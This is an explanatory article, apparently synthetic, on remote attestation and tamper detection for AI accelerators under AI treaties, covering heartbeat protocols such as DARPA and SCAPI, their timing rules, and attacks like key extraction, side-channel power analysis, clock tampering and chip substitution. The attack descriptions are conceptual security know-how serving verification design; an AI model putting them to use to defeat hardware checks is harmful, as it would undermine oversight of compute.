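# Remote attestation and physical-tampering detection for AI accelerators

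## Remote attestation and why AI governance needs trusted hardware

Remote attestation lets a device give a distant party signed evidence of its identity and state, especially the software it runs. It became widely known through the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for ordinary computers. A company can use attestation to decide whether a laptop may join the office network, and a hospital can use it to decide whether another machine may receive patient records. Researchers in AI governance want to use it for a different purpose, which is to let a regulator or a party to a treaty check how someone else uses AI hardware without relying on the owner's word.

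An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU or TPU, that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. One accelerator is far too slow to train a large model, so developers link large numbers of them over a fast network into a training cluster that works on a single model. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body responsible for the TPM standard, describes machines with hundreds of racks and thousands of TPUs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes any use of thousands of AI chips for several months as large-scale.

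### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a government inspectorate wants to check an accelerator in a foreign data centre. The accelerator is the prover, the device whose identity and state are being checked, and the inspectorate's server is the verifier. The manufacturer has put a private signing key inside the chip and issued a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The inspectorate has also registered this particular chip in a trusted first step called enrolment. The exchange then runs as follows.

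1. The verifier generates a random number that nobody could have predicted, a nonce, and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover measures its software. A measurement is a cryptographic digest, a short string that a hash function computes from the code and that comes out quite different if even one bit of the code changes.
3. The prover signs the nonce and the measurement together with its private key, and returns the result with its certificate.
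4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts. It checks that the signature fits the chip's public key and covers the nonce it sent, and it compares the measurement with the value it expects for approved software.

The prover returns σ = Sign(sk, n ‖ m), where sk is the private key, n is the nonce, m is the measurement and ‖ joins two strings. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), reduces the process to three operations: request, attest and verify.

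Step 2 is complicated because a computer starts in stages, and malicious code at one stage could misreport the next. *Things, Trouble, Trust* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) explains how a TPM deals with this. Each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one before handing over control, and the TPM adds the resulting digest, m, to a register. Software cannot overwrite this register directly and can only extend it by the rule new value = H(old value ‖ m), where H is the hash function. The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious program loaded partway through cannot remove its own digest, which the previous program has already recorded.

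The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, defines a vocabulary for remote attestation in *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). The prover is the Attester, and its signed report is Evidence. The Verifier appraises the Evidence using input from an Endorser and a Reference Value Provider, both typically the manufacturer. The Endorser vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, and the Reference Value Provider supplies the values that good software should produce. The Verifier passes its result to a Relying Party, which decides how to act on it. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation has no effect on security unless someone grants or withholds something based on the result.

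The division of roles matters for a treaty because it shows whom each side has to trust. If the manufacturer is based in one of two rival states, the other state depends on its rival's industry for both the certificate and the list of good software.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the report after the verifier created the nonce. The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report that showed a healthy device.

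A nonce does not show that the measurement itself is recent. If the verifier accepts only answers that arrive within ten seconds of sending the nonce, a valid answer shows that the chip signed it within those ten seconds, but the chip may have computed the digest when it started up forty days earlier and stored it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a remedy in which the prover also reports how long before signing it took the measurement. The verifier adds that age to the time since it sent the nonce and compares the sum with its limit. This works only if the verifier trusts the prover to report the age correctly.

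Even a recent measurement identifies the code but doesn't show what happened to it while it ran. Abera and colleagues give the example of return-oriented programming, in which an attacker corrupts a running program's memory so that it executes harmless fragments of its own code in a harmful order. The digest stays the same because the attacker injects no code. For this reason, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats a report that passes every check only as evidence that the remote system *launched* with the approved software in a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the rest of the machine. The strength of that evidence depends on the make of TEE, how current the list of expected values is, and the vendor's attestation service.

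Remote attestation assumes that the signing key has never left an intact chip, but the exchange does not test this. Someone who has copied the key can take the verifier's fresh nonce, attach the digest of the approved software, and sign both on any computer. The certificate, signature, nonce and digest all pass the verifier's checks, so it cannot distinguish this response from one produced by the intact chip.

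Anyone relying on an attestation has to assume that certain hardware and keys behave correctly. These are called the root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components about which the device produces no evidence, so somebody has to vouch for them, beginning in the factory. If the manufacturer generates keys outside the chips and copies them in, each key exists unencrypted somewhere on the premises for a while, protected in some plants mainly by locked doors. A chip that generates its own key avoids this, but the manufacturer must still make sure that it certifies the chip's public key and not one that an attacker has introduced on the production line.

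### Five separate claims

Treating a passing report as general assurance can mean accepting at least five separate claims, each of which can be true while another is false.

| Claim | A case in which it holds | What fails in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: this is the registered chip | The chip starts with altered firmware. Its signature is valid, but the digest does not match. | Software state |
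| Software state: the device runs approved code | The verifier checks only the make of the chip, and the owner lets a healthy chip of the same model answer for the registered one. | Identity |
| Presence: the device was there to answer in a given interval | The chip answers every challenge on time from a data centre in another country. | Location |
| Location: the device is where the owner declared it to be | The chip sits in its declared rack, but someone has opened it and read out its keys. | Physical integrity |
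| Physical integrity: nobody has interfered with the hardware | An untouched chip drops off the network because a cable has failed. | Presence |

The basic exchange provides direct evidence of an accelerator's identity and software state. It also provides some evidence that the accelerator was present, though strictly it shows only that the key was present. It provides no evidence of location. It cannot establish physical integrity because its results are reliable only if the hardware has not been tampered with.

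The mix-up of chips in the table's second case is a practical risk. A verifier that trusts a manufacturer's certificate will by default accept every healthy device from that manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues warn against this when only particular devices are permitted, such as when a firm wants only its own laptops on its network. If an inspectorate registered ten thousand particular chips but accepted any genuine chip, the owner could keep a few compliant ones just to respond to its checks.

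*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying chip location, verifying compute workloads and anti-tamper hardware as separate open problems. None of the five claims covers the workload, meaning what a chip actually computed. Approved software can run a forbidden training job unless the software itself records or prevents it.

### What attackers can reach

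How far we can rely on the assumption about the key depends on the attacker. The clearest definitions of attackers are in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024), which reviews 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices.

A *software adversary* can change any memory outside the device's protected area but cannot reach the attestation key inside it. Designers made attestation to counter this attacker, but some malware can still evade it. If the malware knows when the next check is due, it can erase itself beforehand and restore the memory to its original state, so the device passes. One defense is to check at unpredictable times.

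A *non-intrusive physical adversary* can read all memory, including the protected area, but cannot write to it. In practice, the attacker uses a side-channel attack, measuring the chip's power draw, timing or electromagnetic radiation to infer the key. The device stays online and works normally throughout.

An *intrusive physical adversary* can read and write everything on a device but must take it offline for some time. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) describe the work in *DARPA*, a protocol for embedded devices that is unrelated to the US defence agency. The attacker removes the chip's packaging mechanically or chemically, strips back layers and places fine probes on the wiring. Some probing is possible while the chip runs, but the attacker must switch it off to open it. Ibrahim and colleagues say the time ranges from several hours to weeks. Kohnhäuser, Büscher and colleagues (2017),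 in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, give much the same range for a specialised laboratory and add that it varies with the device's tamper resistance and the attacker's resources. Both papers took the figure from earlier hardware-security literature on much simpler devices, so it is weak evidence about a modern accelerator.

Abera and colleagues distinguish intrusive attackers who only extract secrets from those who also alter the hardware, for example by adding memory. They judge that attestation with a TPM withstands every type of attacker except perhaps the intrusive ones, against whom its security depends on how well the particular TPM resists tampering.

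Most protocols ignore physical attackers. According to Banks and colleagues, the usual reason is that defending against them is infeasible in most settings. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification for a single device on secure premises. That simplification is unreasonable when the attacker owns the premises.

### Evidence from chips that someone else owns

Existing rules on AI computing rely on figures that developers report themselves. The EU's AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, because it presumes that they pose systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to confirm that reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

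The problem is more acute between states. A government may be unwilling to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same, because limiting itself alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for verification that works even against a state determined to hide a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives examples of what a treaty partner might want to confirm: how much computation and data a training run used, how many parameters the model had, or whether the developer trained it on particular types of data. The chips that ran the training are an obvious source of this evidence, but they belong to the party under suspicion.

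This reverses the usual situation. In research on embedded devices, the operator deploys the devices, wants them to stay uncompromised and worries about outsiders. In cloud computing, the customer worries about the company that runs the machines, but can rely on a third party, the chip vendor. A Trusted Computing Group article notes that customers can check the vendor's certificate themselves, and that collusion is less likely when the vendor and cloud operator are separate firms. It acknowledges that these safeguards fall short when a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. A digest is then of little use to a customer who cannot find out what code it represents, so the article recommends independent audits and public copies of the software.

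Earlier work already considers device owners with a motive to cheat. Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many cases the user or owner of a device must not be able to extract its keys, and they give mobile phones as an example. A phone's owner rarely has a laboratory, but a state or state-backed company that owns AI accelerators may have one, and it also controls the building, staff, power supply and network cables. Some familiar reassurances about physical attacks then fail. Ibrahim and colleagues set side-channel attacks aside partly because the attacker would have to keep bulky equipment next to the device for anything from a few minutes to a day, and somebody would very likely notice, but in the owner's own data centre everyone who might notice works for the owner.

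The supply chain is another problem. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip security features could offer the fullest view of how a chip is being used, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe difficulties, since a state may suspect that its rival was involved in the design. To avoid this problem, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in and out of a whole data centre, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

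Attestation covers only chips that someone has enrolled. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company, but hundreds of thousands of the rest, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Even a perfect attestation scheme would not reveal a secret cluster of those chips, so investigators would have to find it using satellites, sales records and informants.

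The key remains the weak point for chips that a verifier knows about. Ansari describes a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a nation-state with physical access. Stealing the key leaves no trace in the attestation exchange. But an intrusive attack takes time, and a chip cannot answer challenges while it is under attack in a laboratory, so Ibrahim and colleagues designed their protocol to treat a device's absence as a possible sign of tampering.

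## How a device's absence can reveal tampering

Absence detection means flagging a device as possibly tampered with because it missed a heartbeat, a signed message showing that the device is present. In DARPA, a protocol from Ibrahim and colleagues, every device in a network regularly sends heartbeats and records the ones it receives. The verifier later collects these logs and looks for gaps.

### Origins in sensor networks

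The idea comes from research on wireless sensor networks, in which large numbers of small battery-powered devices, or nodes, monitor a forest for fire or a battlefield for troop movements. Nobody guards the nodes, so anyone who finds one can take it. Strong physical protection was too expensive. *Security of Wireless Sensor Networks in the Presence of Captured Nodes* (Bahari, 2008) puts the price of a tamper-resistant IBM module that banks used at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of a typical node.

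The standard Dolev-Yao model doesn't cover this kind of theft either. Its attacker can read, block or insert messages anywhere in a network but cannot take a node apart and learn its secrets. In *Handling New Adversaries in Secure Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Gligor called for a model that includes physical capture and proposed that nodes cooperate to detect it, since no node can do so alone.

Hartung, Balasalle and Han (2005), in *Node Compromise in Sensor Networks*, suggested marking any node that had moved as possibly compromised. Conti and Di Pietro (2008), in *Emergent Properties*, used the nodes' own movement to detect captures. Two nodes that move around the same area should meet again before long, and if one fails to turn up, someone may have taken it. In their experiments, this detected captures in under 2,000 seconds, compared with about 9,000 for their benchmark.

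*Mobility and Cooperation to Thwart Node Capture Attacks in MANETs* (2009) describes a simpler scheme for comparison. Each node periodically sends a base station evidence that it is present, and the station revokes the identity of any node that misses its deadline. If there is no base station, the nodes broadcast this evidence to one another. This is already close to DARPA. In the paper, a suspected node also gets a chance to prove that it is still there before the others revoke it.

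Ibrahim and colleagues noted that the earlier schemes for mobile networks missed some captures, and that all the earlier schemes were vulnerable to remote software attacks. DARPA therefore combines absence detection with attestation of the devices' software.

### The argument and its premises

DARPA is for a network that the verifier leaves alone most of the time. The verifier returns at intervals of at most T_att to attest the devices, and in between they monitor each other. To capture a device, in the paper's sense, is to disconnect it and attack it physically. The argument has four premises:

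1. Capturing a device takes it offline for at least T_cap, the capture time.
2. Nobody can forge the heartbeat of an uncaptured device, and each heartbeat is valid only for the round in which the device sent it.
3. Rounds of heartbeats recur at an interval T_hb, which is shorter than T_cap by a sufficient margin.
4. Between one attestation and the next, at least one device escapes capture and keeps an accurate log.

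Suppose an attacker removes device K just after it has sent a heartbeat. The next round begins before the attacker has K's key, so K's heartbeat is missing, and an uncaptured device Z records its absence. An hour later the attacker may have the key and be able to sign a valid heartbeat for the missed round, but Z has already closed that round and will not accept it.

The verifier collects every log, so it doesn't need to identify Z. A captured device can submit a false log, but it can't change what Z recorded.

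Ibrahim and colleagues draw two conclusions, which they call Alert and Normalcy. According to Alert, if an attacker captures some but not all of the devices between two attestations, the log of at least one uncaptured device will be missing at least one heartbeat from another device. According to Normalcy, if all the logs match and contain every device's heartbeat for every round, no device was absent for longer than T_cap. Given the first premise, this means that nobody captured a device.

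A device's absence does not prove that it was captured, because a lost message, a crash or a break in the network can also make it appear absent. Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false alarms because their priority is to avoid missed attacks. The 2009 scheme has the same problem, since it would revoke a node with a flat battery just as it would a stolen one. Gligor warned that revoking nodes by mistake could split a network into parts that can no longer communicate.

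A gap in contact is therefore better treated as a reason to inspect a device than as proof of capture. *Detection of Node Capture Attack in Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Agrawal, Das and Lopez, describes such an inspection. When a node returns after an unusually long silence, a better-equipped node nearby checks its program memory against a stored copy. The check detects reprogramming, but it would miss an attacker who copied the node's secrets and left its program unchanged.

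### Heartbeats and collection

Before deployment, each device receives its own private signing key, the verifier's public key, and the identity and public key of every other device. It also has a clock that differs from any other device's by at most δ_t. The heartbeat phase then runs every T_hb:

1. A device begins round p when its timer expires or a neighbour's heartbeat arrives.
2. It writes a heartbeat containing the round number p, the current time and its own identity. It signs this message, logs it and broadcasts it to its neighbours.
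3. When it receives another device's heartbeat, it checks the timestamp and signature. If both are valid and the heartbeat is new, it logs the heartbeat and passes it on, so that devices with no direct link also receive it.
4. It stops when it has heard from every device or when a time limit, t_acc, runs out. It treats any device it has not heard from as absent for that round.

Ordinary attestation uses a nonce from the verifier to show that an answer is fresh. Here the verifier is away and cannot send one, so the protocol uses the round number and timestamp instead, which makes it dependent on the clocks.

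When the verifier returns, it runs the collection phase:

1. It signs a random challenge and a timestamp and sends them to the devices.
2. Each device checks the signature and timestamp. It replies with all its logs since the last attestation, signing them together with the challenge.
3. The verifier checks each signature and compares the logs, which show which devices were absent and in which rounds.

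In the full protocol, the devices attest their software at the same time, using SEDA, an earlier protocol for groups of devices. Z records a gap immediately, but the verifier learns of it only at the next collection. If the verifier collects once a week, an attacker could have nearly a week to use a stolen key.

Signatures are expensive for small devices, so Ibrahim and colleagues also designed a cheaper version with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that only holders of a shared secret key can compute or check. In this version, device i keeps a single flag, OK_i, which begins at 1 and changes to 0 if any device misses any round. At collection it computes a MAC on the flag and the verifier's challenge N, using a key K_i that it shares with the verifier. The devices combine their MACs as they pass them along:

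R = mac(K_1, OK_1 ‖ N) ⊕ mac(K_2, OK_2 ‖ N) ⊕ … ⊕ mac(K_s, OK_s ‖ N)

Here s is the number of devices and ⊕ is XOR, an operation that combines strings of bits without making them longer. The verifier holds all the keys, so it can calculate what R would be if every flag were 1. If the result matches the actual R, no device missed a round. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which device was absent or when.

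This version also allows some forgeries. Each device vouches for the heartbeats it passes to its neighbours, so a captured device can forge heartbeats for absent devices. However, it cannot hide its own earlier absence, because an uncaptured device has already set its flag to 0 and nothing sent over the network can set it back to 1.

### Choosing the heartbeat interval

The time limit t_acc has to allow for clock differences and for slow messages. If t_tx is the longest time a message takes to travel between any two devices, then t_acc = δ_t + t_tx. Ibrahim and colleagues give this rule for the heartbeat interval:

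2·t_acc < T_hb < T_cap − t_acc − δ_t

The upper limit comes from the attacker's best timing. Suppose Z's timer starts a round at time t. The target's clock may be ahead of Z's by δ_t, so the target may send its heartbeat as early as t − δ_t, and the attacker can disconnect it straight afterwards. Z starts the next round at t + T_hb and accepts heartbeats for another δ_t + t_tx. The longest absence that could go unnoticed is the difference between these two moments:

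(t + T_hb + δ_t + t_tx) − (t − δ_t) = T_hb + 2δ_t + t_tx

This has to be less than T_cap, or the attacker could extract the key in time to sign the next heartbeat. Replacing δ_t + t_tx with t_acc and rearranging gives the upper limit. The lower limit ensures that devices stop accepting heartbeats for one round before any arrive for the next.

In a network where clocks differ by at most 1 second, messages take up to 4 seconds and capture takes at least an hour, t_acc is 5 seconds and T_hb must lie between 10 seconds and 3,600 − 5 − 1 = 3,594 seconds. With a heartbeat every ten minutes, a device could be away for at most 606 seconds without leaving a gap, so an attack that took 600 seconds, a sixth of the assumed minimum, could escape detection by only 6 seconds. With a heartbeat every 3,594 seconds, a device could be away for the full hour, which leaves no margin if capture is faster than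 assumed.

An interval can satisfy the rule only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which requires T_cap to be greater than 3·t_acc + δ_t (16 seconds in this network). Absence detection is therefore impossible against a faster attack.

### What DARPA costs

Ibrahim and colleagues tested DARPA in a network simulator. They represented cryptographic operations as delays, using timings from TyTAN, a security design for small embedded devices. The simulated links carried 20 kilobits per second, the minimum for ZigBee, a low-power wireless standard. With MACs, one round of heartbeats among 1,000 devices took about 13 seconds. The researchers judged this realistic because it was shorter than T_cap.

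If 13 seconds is also the longest message delay and clocks differ by up to 1 second, t_acc is 14 seconds. The timing rule then requires a heartbeat interval of more than 28 seconds, and the scheme works only if capture takes more than 43 seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues expect an invasive attack to take several hours, which is still far longer than that.

Collecting full signed logs is slower. In a network of s devices, each device returns lists covering all s devices, so traffic and time grow with the square of the network's size. With MACs, the reply stays the same length however many devices contribute. Ibrahim and colleagues also estimated energy use over 20 rounds from published figures for the TelosB, a common sensor node. Energy use grew with the square of the network's size with signatures and linearly with MACs. All these figures are for small, slow devices and are a poor guide to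 the overhead in a data centre, where links are many orders of magnitude faster.

The DARPA paper lists heavy heartbeat traffic among the protocol's limitations. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, other protocols detect absence in two ways. Some, such as SCAPI, frequently change a secret that devices need for attestation, so a device that misses an update cannot take part again. Others attest every device more often than once per capture time. HolA reduces traffic by attesting devices regularly and starting heartbeats only after one fails to respond. The heartbeats continue until the device answers or has been missing for the full capture time.

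### Attacks that leave the device online

Ibrahim and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks as a separate problem. But if an attacker can obtain the key from a working device, the heartbeats continue, and the first premise, that an attacker must take the device offline, is false.

In *Stealthy Compromise of Wireless Sensor Nodes with Power Analysis Attacks*, De Meulenaer and Standaert tested whether this was possible on two widely used sensor nodes. They recovered encryption keys from both by measuring the nodes' power consumption. Throughout the preparations, they checked that the nodes kept sending the right messages at the right times, and they found no disruption that a monitoring scheme would notice. For a second type of cryptography, they recovered only one bit of a key, but they argue that repeating the same steps would reveal the rest.

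They assumed the attacker could easily reach the node and nobody was watching, as in the owner's own data centre. The nodes also had no built-in defences against power analysis, so the result does not show that the same attack would work on a well-protected chip.

Even so, de Meulenaer and Standaert consider absence detection "far from being useless", since it stops many other kinds of attack. They recommend combining it with side-channel defences inside the device. Those defences leave attackers more reliant on methods that take the device offline, which absence detection can detect.

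### Heartbeats at the wrong time

The second premise was harder to satisfy than Ibrahim and colleagues first expected. They found that their protocol combining heartbeats with software attestation failed against an attacker who used malware as well as physical capture. Such an attacker takes one device away while infecting all the others and tampering with their clocks so that they keep the current round open for longer than T_cap. Once the attacker has the key, the captured device sends its heartbeat, and the others accept it as on time.

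An attacker can also set a device's clock forward. Ahmadi and colleagues describe an attack on ordinary attestation in which malware does this to make the device produce healthy reports for later use. The same method could give an attacker a stock of valid heartbeats to send while the device is in the laboratory.

Ibrahim and colleagues' solution is a clock that no software can change. They say that a cheap commercial part is enough and needs no physical protection. This is reasonable if an attacker would have to capture the device to reach the clock. It is less reassuring if the clock is a separate part on a circuit board that the attacker owns, because the attacker might interfere with it while the main chip keeps running. As an alternative, they suggest that the device record the time of the last heartbeat in a small area of memory that only protected code can write to, so that it can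 recognise and reject backdated heartbeats.

Heartbeats must also use keys unique to each device. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of SIMPLE+, an attestation protocol in which every device holds the same two keys, so anyone who captures one device can impersonate the entire network. If heartbeats used shared keys, an attacker could capture one device and use its keys to forge heartbeats for every device that later went absent.

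### Tampering before enrolment

Heartbeats can show only that a device has been present since it joined the network. DARPA assumes that someone, perhaps the verifier, has installed the keys before deployment, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not examine what might happen before then. If an attacker copied a key in the factory or during shipping, the original device could stay online for years with no gaps in its log while someone used the copied key elsewhere.

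The verifier therefore needs another reason to trust the hardware at enrolment, such as an inspection or a key that the chip generated for itself. It also has to account for the time between enrolment and the first heartbeat, because a device can be offline in a crate for weeks without missing a round. The same applies to a device that is away for repair for longer than T_cap, because its earlier heartbeats are not evidence of what happened to it while it was away.

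### Capture of every device

Ibrahim and colleagues say that no protocol of this kind can withstand an attacker who captures every device, so they assume that at least one escapes capture between attestations. That assumption is plausible for sensors scattered over a large area or devices in different parts of a factory, but much less plausible when one organisation owns all the devices and keeps them in one building.

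Agrawal and colleagues raise a related objection to schemes in which only a node's neighbours monitor it. The neighbours may be malicious and report an absent node as present. DARPA avoids this problem by having every device monitor every other, so a single honest device's log exposes the absence. This monitoring accounts for much of the heartbeat traffic. As future work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose sending heartbeats only to neighbours, but the objection would then apply again. They also propose that if an attacker can capture up to k devices between attestations, each device should have at least k + 1 witnesses in every round, so that at least one is honest.

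The verifier could instead keep the log on its own machine, much as the base station does in the 2009 scheme. It would then not matter if the attacker had captured all the other devices, as long as the verifier's machine was intact and the heartbeats could reach it. The 2009 paper rejected a central station for mobile networks because it creates a single point of failure and drains some nodes' batteries faster than others. Battery life doesn't matter in a data centre, but a single point of failure still does, because every device would appear absent if the connection to the verifier's machine broke.

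### Capture times that fall

T_cap has to be the time taken by the fastest attack, which is difficult to know. In *Tampering with Motes*, Becher, Benenson and Dornseif (2006) evaluated physical attacks on sensor nodes because it was still unknown how much effort they took. According to the summary of their results in *Mobility and Cooperation to Thwart Node Capture Attacks in MANETs*, attacks with plug-in equipment took about five minutes, those that involved soldering took more than thirty, and the most invasive could take hours. Hartung and colleagues copied the entire memory of an unprotected node in less than a minute, using cheap equipment and free software.

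In the earlier example, heartbeats would have to be less than 294 seconds apart if capture took five minutes, and less than 54 seconds apart if it took one minute.

Faster attacks are more dangerous when the verifier is unaware of them and can't adapt. Suppose a network sends heartbeats every ten minutes because everyone believes that capture takes an hour, but an attacker finds a method that takes five minutes. The attacker can disconnect a device just after one heartbeat and extract its key in time for the next. The logs show no missing heartbeat, so the verifier wrongly concludes that nobody captured a device.

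Hartung and colleagues had pointed out a similar mistake in LEAP, a protocol for distributing keys to sensor nodes. LEAP gave every node the same temporary key and relied on the nodes to erase it before anyone could compromise one of them. If nodes dropped from an aircraft needed tens of minutes to set up their network, an attacker who could extract the key in seconds had plenty of time to do so before it was erased.

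Bahari treats capture time as random rather than assuming a fixed minimum. It depends on the node's protection, the conditions at the site, and the attacker's skill and equipment. In his scheme, neighbouring nodes regularly ping each other, and he calculates the chance of missing a capture and the expected time until a false alarm. He found that monitoring each node with a group of neighbours was more secure and used fewer resources than monitoring in pairs. On this view, a heartbeat interval can make a missed attack less likely but cannot guarantee detection.

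This suits a treaty verifier better than a fixed T_cap, because a state has good reason to keep its fastest method secret. The verifier can leave a wide margin by setting T_hb close to its lower limit, or ask for an enclosure that makes the chip slower to open. But shorter intervals increase traffic and add rounds in which a lost message could make a healthy device look absent.

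## Checking many devices at once

Attesting devices one at a time is slow when there are thousands of them and every message must cross several weak radio links. Collective attestation attests many devices in one run of a protocol. The devices share the work by checking one another or merging their reports, and the verifier receives a short result for the whole network.

### Passing results up a tree

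Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, designed the first protocol of this kind, which DARPA later used for its software checks. When a device joins the network, it exchanges certificates with each neighbour. Afterwards each of the two holds the digest of the other's approved software and a secret key that only the pair shares. Attestation then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, the initiator. The initiator creates a session number and sends a request to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs.
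2. Each device takes the first neighbour that sent it the request as its parent and rejects later copies, so nobody counts it twice. The links between parents and children form a tree.
3. Each device measures its software and sends its parent a MAC over the digest. The parent compares this with the MAC that approved software would produce.
4. Each device also sends its parent two counts: β, the number of devices below it in the tree that passed, and τ, the number below it that took part. The parent adds up the counts from its children and includes the children themselves.
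5. The initiator signs the final counts together with the nonce and its own digest, and sends them to the verifier.

In a network of s devices, the verifier accepts the result if the signature is valid, the initiator's digest is correct, and β = τ = s − 1. The response is the same length whether the network has ten devices or a million.

Devices at the same level of the tree work in parallel, so the running time depends mainly on the number of levels. If every device has eight children, seven levels below the initiator are enough for a million devices. Asokan and colleagues simulated networks of that size, using timings for a 24 MHz microcontroller, and attestation took less than 1.6 seconds. Attestation was far slower in a chain, where each device has only one child, because the running time grew in proportion to the number of devices.

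SEDA is designed to resist only software attacks. Each device reports the results for all the devices below it in the tree, so an attacker who extracts one device's keys can forge the results for that device and everything below it. In a balanced binary tree of 100,000 devices, the keys of a device directly below the initiator would let an attacker forge the results for about half the network.

Asokan and colleagues suggest having both the parent and the grandparent check each device, which works as long as the attacker does not capture two neighbouring devices. They also sketch a way to detect missing devices. At regular intervals, the devices use a secret rule to select one device, which collects the identities of all the devices present, compares them with a master list and broadcasts any that are missing. The others exclude the missing devices from later attestations. The lists of identities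 get longer as the network grows, so in simulations of up to 200,000 devices the running time grew linearly, even when the devices were arranged in a tree.

### From n² messages to n

The number of heartbeats grows much faster in DARPA, the scheme that Ibrahim and colleagues designed. Every device must receive a heartbeat from every other device, so n devices need n(n − 1) deliveries in each round, and doubling the size of the network roughly quadruples the total. For 100,000 devices, that is about 10 billion deliveries. With a round every ten minutes, each device has to check about 167 heartbeats a second.

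Kohnhäuser and colleagues set out to make the number of messages proportional to n. They point out that no scheme can do better, because each device has to send or receive at least one message to show that it is present. In their protocol, SCAPI (called SCAP in the 2017 preprint), one device, the leader, issues a new group secret in each period, and every other device obtains it from a single neighbour.

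The handover takes three messages totaling 35 bytes. In a network of 100,000 devices, that comes to about 300,000 messages and 3.5 megabytes per period, not counting some extra announcements to devices that already have the secret.

### A secret that expires

At enrolment, the network's operator gives each device the group secrets for the current and next periods, a device key known only to that device and the operator, and a key pair for setting up a separate channel key with each neighbour. SCAPI calls the group secret a heartbeat, but unlike DARPA's heartbeats, it has to stay confidential.

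Let H_t be the group secret for period t, and let k_ij be the channel key that devices i and j share. At the start of period t:

1. The leader makes H_t the current secret, generates a random H_{t+1} for the next period, and announces to its neighbours that a new secret is available.
2. A neighbour encrypts a fixed string under H_t ⊕ k_ij and returns it.
3. The leader decrypts the reply. If it recovers the string, the neighbour must hold both keys, so the leader sends it H_{t+1}, encrypted in the same way.
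4. The neighbour stores H_{t+1} and makes the same announcement to its own neighbours, and so on through the network.

A device therefore needs the old secret to get the new one. Suppose device K misses an update because an attacker has taken it to a laboratory. When K returns, it cannot complete step 2, so no healthy device will send it the next secret, or any later one, until the operator enrols it again. K cannot compute new secrets from old ones because the leader generates each one at random.

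The channel keys block a less obvious attack. If devices encrypted each new secret under the old group secret alone, an attacker could record the network's traffic while K was in the laboratory. The attacker could then read the last secret in K's memory, use it to decrypt the next secret in the recording, and repeat this until they reached the current one. Channel keys prevent this because the recorded messages passed between other pairs of devices, whose keys K never held.

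### Why the period is at most half the capture time

DARPA allows a heartbeat interval almost as long as T_cap, but SCAPI's period can be no longer than T_cap/2 because a device that an attacker takes already holds the next period's secret.

Suppose that periods last 30 minutes and start on the hour and the half hour. Just after 12:00, K receives the secret for the period from 12:30 to 13:00, and at 12:01 an attacker disconnects K. If extracting K's keys takes 55 minutes, the attacker has that secret by 12:56, while it is still current, and can use it to request the secret for the period starting at 13:00. K then returns to the network without having missed anything. If the extraction takes an hour, it finishes at 13:01, after the secret has expired.

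The lockout is certain only if an attack lasts at least two full periods (T_cap ≥ 2δ, where δ is the length of a period). Kohnhäuser and colleagues prove this for devices whose clocks agree exactly. Real clocks differ slightly, so in practice the period would need to be somewhat shorter.

### Yes-or-no answers and lists of names

To attest the network, the operator sends out a timestamp, ts, and a list of approved software. A device whose software isn't on the list takes no further part. Every other device i encrypts ts under its device key K_i to produce a 16-byte value, A_i. Parents merge their own value with those of their children by XOR, much as devices do in the cheaper version of DARPA:

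R = A_1 ⊕ A_2 ⊕ … ⊕ A_n

The operator holds all the device keys, so it can calculate what R should be. Devices encrypt these messages using the current group secret, so a device the protocol has locked out cannot add its value. If any device is missing, R does not match the expected value and the operator knows something is wrong.

This yes-or-no answer is reliable even if an attacker has captured every device except one. The attacker can compute n − 1 of the values but not the last, and the remaining device will not send its value to anyone who lacks the current secret.

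A "no" does not show which devices are missing, however. To find out, the operator asks for a report that also contains a string of n bits, one per device, in which a 1 means that the device's value is included. The operator then computes R for only the devices marked 1. This makes the report more useful but easier to forge, because R no longer has to include every device's value.

An attacker who has captured six of ten devices can compute those six devices' values, merge them and submit a report that lists the six as healthy and the four honest devices as missing. Every calculation in the report is correct, so the operator cannot tell that the devices listed as healthy are the captured ones. Kohnhäuser and colleagues address this by accepting a report only if it contains values from at least half of the devices, and by assuming that the attacker has captured fewer than half. An attacker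 with four of the ten devices could not produce the five values required.

The operator can save traffic by first asking for a yes-or-no answer and requesting device names only if the answer is no. But the names are still reliable only if a majority of devices are honest, which is an even stronger assumption than DARPA's requirement of one uncaptured device. The verifier's own machine could avoid this assumption by acting as leader and asking each device to prove that it held the current secret.

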